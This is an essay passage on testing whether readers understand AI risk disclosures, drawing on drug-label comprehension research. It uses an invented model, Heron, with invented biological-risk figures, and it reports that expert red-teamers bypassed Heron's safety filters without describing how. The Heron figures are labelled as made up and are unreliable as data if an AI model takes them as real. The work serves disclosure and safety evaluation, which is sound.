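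European regulators use much smaller tests. Kim Sherwood of the Swedish medicines regulator explains in *User test* that people should be able to find the information in a leaflet, understand it and act on it. *European Public Assessment Report (EPAR) summaries for the public* (Raynor and Bryant, 2013) describes the usual target as 90% of readers finding each point and 90% of those understanding it. That means 81% of readers, or about 16 in 20, both find and understand each point.

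Yang and colleagues report a test of the European Commission's own leaflet design against this standard. When 20 people tried the leaflet, at least 16 answered correctly on only 3 of 15 key points. With a matched group, an alternative based on information design principles reached that level on 8 of the 15. The alternative was better, but it would also have failed a test that required every point to pass.

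In another study of three leaflets that followed the European rules, readers located only 75% of the topics but understood about 90% of what they found. Finding the information was harder than understanding it, and it is probably harder still in a 200-page system card.

A pass from 20 readers is weak evidence that the public will understand a disclosure. If 16 of them answer correctly, the 95% interval runs from 56% to 94%, and a message that only 70% of the public understands would still get at least 16 correct answers in about one test in four. Small tests are good at exposing bad wording, but a developer needs hundreds of readers, as in the naloxone study, to establish that the wording works.

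### From understanding to acting

The FDA warns that these tests do not predict behavior. For example, 86% of participants in Opill's label test understood the warning about unexplained bleeding, but in a separate study with an earlier version of the label, more than half of the women who had such bleeding and had not discussed it with a doctor told interviewers that the pill was right for them. The group was small and the wording slightly different, but applying a warning to yourself is evidently harder than applying it to someone else.

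Yang and colleagues found no study that directly showed fewer medication errors, side effects, hospital stays or deaths after patient information improved. Few researchers had looked, so better labels may well prevent harm. But in a trial with 1,397 adults, people made no better decisions with two one-page guides than with a four-page one, even though they understood the shorter guides better.

A test should focus on what customers and officials would do after reading the system card. A clear card will not deter an attacker, so it can reduce misuse only by leading customers to add precautions or officials to demand them.

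### One finding in three versions

Suppose a company is about to release a model called Heron with incomplete evidence about its biological weapons risk. Heron does well on written questions, its laboratory trial was too small to support a conclusion, and its filters stop most but not all attackers. The company, the model, the figures and the drafts below are invented.

The public statement has to work for someone who reads nothing else:

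> Heron can answer hard questions about viruses. We do not know whether it would help a beginner make a biological weapon. In our laboratory trial, 14 of 60 beginners finished a harmless practice task with Heron, and 9 of 60 finished it with only the internet. That difference could be due to chance. Our filters block dangerous biology questions, but 2 of our 40 expert testers got past them. Our experts put the chance of a biological attack that kills 1,000 people or more in the next year at 21 in 10,000 with Heron and 20 in 10,000 without it. This is a judgement, and we have low confidence in it. We will revise this estimate if our larger trial, due in March, shows that Heron helps beginners, or if someone publishes a way past the filters. You can keep using Heron for everyday tasks and schoolwork. It may refuse some biology questions.

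Customers need the same finding with instructions:

> Heron gives expert-level written answers about viruses. We cannot yet tell whether this helps beginners in a laboratory. In our practice task, 14 of 60 beginners finished with Heron and 9 of 60 finished without it. The filters are on by default. They blocked 12 of 200 legitimate virology questions, and 2 of 40 expert testers got past them. We estimate, with low confidence, that Heron adds 1 in 10,000 to the chance of an attack that kills 1,000 or more people in the next year. If your work does not involve biology, you do not need to change anything. If your staff work with viruses, apply for vetted access, which takes five working days, and keep a log of their biology conversations. If the public uses your product, leave the filters on. Tell us within 24 hours if anyone gets past them. We will email you within three days if a bypass or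 the March trial changes this advice.

The regulator's entry gives enough detail for a specialist to disagree:

| Item | Entry |
| --- | --- |
| Capability | With refusals removed, Heron answered 122 of 200 virology questions correctly (61%, 95% interval 54% to 68%). Thirty virologists averaged 40%. |
| Evidence on uplift | Eight-week trial with 120 beginners. The Heron group's success rate was 8 percentage points higher (95% interval from 6 points lower to 22 points higher). |
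| Safeguards | Forty experts attacked the public version for two weeks each. Two succeeded (5%, 95% interval 1% to 17%). We have filed their methods confidentially. Staff check every week that the filters are running on all platforms, including those for contractors. |
| Remaining risk | 21 in 10,000 per year with Heron and 20 in 10,000 without it, for an attack that kills 1,000 people or more. Twelve experts' estimates of the increase ranged from 0 to 10 in 10,000. |
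| Confidence | Low. The trial could have missed a large benefit, and two experts think that we give too little weight to skilled attackers. |
| What would change the judgement | Upward: the 400-person trial finds a statistically significant benefit, or a public bypass works for more than seven days. Downward: the trial rules out a benefit of 10 points or more. |

All three versions use the same figures, so a journalist who compares them will not find a contradiction. Giving the public the figure "21 in 10,000" is the riskiest choice. Some readers will assume that the experts can tell 21 from 20, although their estimates of the increase ranged from 0 to 10. The company could instead write "We do not know how much risk Heron adds", and test both versions to see which misleads fewer people.

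### Questions, readers and pass marks

A test for Heron has to record which way each reader goes wrong. Two wrong answers to the same question can have opposite consequences, and a simple percentage correct would treat them alike. Interviewers should therefore ask open questions and sort the answers afterwards:

| Question | Correct | False alarm | Complacency | Pass mark |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
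| What did the laboratory trial find? | It did not settle whether Heron helps beginners | Heron helps beginners make weapons | Heron does not help beginners | 85% |
| How well do the filters work? | They stop most attempts, but some experts got past them | They are useless | Nobody can get past them | 90% |
| Lena uses Heron for biology homework. What should she do? | Carry on, and expect some refusals | Stop using it | Look for a way around the refusals | 80% |
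| What, if anything, should your company change? (customers only) | Whatever the advice for its kind of work says | Give up Heron or add controls it does not need | Skip precautions it does need | 85% |

The second question has the highest mark because a customer who believes that nobody can defeat the filters has no reason to keep a log. The company could also limit how many readers answer that nobody can get past the filters. If no more than 10 of 400 readers give that answer, the upper end of the 95% interval stays below 5%.

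The last question is about the customer's own company, for the reason that Opill's maker had to ask women about themselves. FDA's *Self-Selection Studies for Nonprescription Drug Products* (2013) recommends sorting people by whether a drug is suitable for them and by whether they chose to take it. The same sorting gives two error rates for Heron's customers:

complacency rate = companies that need precautions but plan none ÷ all companies that need precautions

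false alarm rate = companies that need no change but restrict or drop Heron ÷ all companies that need no change

Suppose 500 customers take the test, 50 of them work with viruses, and all 500 decide to change nothing. Then 90% of them are right, but the complacency rate is 100%.

Each version needs its own readers. The last column of this table gives the 95% interval if 90% of the group answer a question correctly:

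| Readers | Version | Number | Interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Adults from the general public, a third of them with limited literacy | Public | 400 | 87% to 93% |
| Customers who work with biology | Customer | 100 | 82% to 95% |
| Other customers | Customer | 200 | 85% to 94% |
| Officials and outside scientists | Regulator | 20 | 68% to 99% |

For large groups, the interval is close to *p* ± 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), where *p* is the share who answer correctly and *n* is the number of readers. With 400 readers and 90% correct, the margin is 2.9 percentage points either way, so the result clears a pass mark of 85% but not one of 90%. Opill's maker planned its test the same way, using 475 people to get a margin of about 2.5 points. The 100 biology customers would need 93 correct answers to clear 85%. Twenty officials are too few for a pass mark to mean much, so the company should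 use their interviews to find problems, and have its own biologists answer their questions.

A good statement can fail a test by chance. If 90% of the public understands a message, it has about a four-in-five chance of clearing an 85% mark in a test with 400 readers. With three such messages, the chance that all three clear the mark is only slightly better than even, if the results are independent. A company should therefore choose few messages and aim for comprehension well above the marks.

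Before the main test, Heron's developer should try the text on ten readers at a time and rewrite it after each round. The main test should then use people who haven't seen the earlier drafts. The developer could also ask twenty journalists to each write a headline from the public statement, since many people will read only the headline. A draft should not pass just because readers say it is clear. Yang and colleagues describe a survey in which 87% of adults who remembered getting an FDA-approved medication guide rated it between "about average" and "very easy" to understand. When other researchers tested 449 patients on such guides, the average score was 52.7%.

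After release, the company can check how customers behave by using its own records to count how many biology customers apply for vetted access and how many other customers leave. These records are more reliable than surveys. When Opill's maker sent women home with the pill, about a third of them reported improbable dosing, and many reported taking more tablets than they had received.

### Cost, speed and reassuring wording

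The main test would require 360 hours of interviews (720 people at half an hour each), plus recruitment and scoring. A company that can afford to train a leading model can afford this, but a small developer might not be able to. Smaller tests still help a good deal. Knapp and colleagues produced their improved sheet in about three months with only 50 readers. Developers could also share the work. The FDA official who led the naloxone study told RAPS, an association for regulatory specialists, that the model label removed much of the development work companies normally do, although they still had to test their own additions. A government institute could similarly test a standard disclosure once, and each developer would test only the parts it changed.

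A more serious objection is that testing takes time. The naloxone interviews took more than ten weeks, while OpenAI announced its doubts about GPT-6 Astra the day after forming them. Delaying that warning to improve its wording would have been a mistake. But a developer can test its sentences long before it has any results, using invented findings like Heron's, and insert the real figures later. If something unexpected happens, the developer should publish at once, test the statement over the following weeks, and note any correction at the top of the page.

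The hardest problem is that a company could use the same interviews to find the wording that worries people least. Scoring complacency as well as false alarm makes this harder, because a soothing draft would fail the question about filters. That scoring would not be enough if the company also chose the messages and marked the answers, as Opill's maker did at first. An outside body should approve the questions and pass marks in advance and rescore a sample of the answers. The company should publish the results of every round, including the drafts that failed. Rewrites should also keep unwelcome facts, a rule that Knapp and colleagues followed with the leukemia sheet.

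Reader tests cannot detect a false statement. If Heron's filters were not running on some platform, contrary to its public statement, readers could score 100% on a test of that statement and all be wrong about the danger. Clear wording would then do more damage than vague wording, because more people would believe it. Someone outside the company therefore needs to check the evidence before anyone tests the wording.
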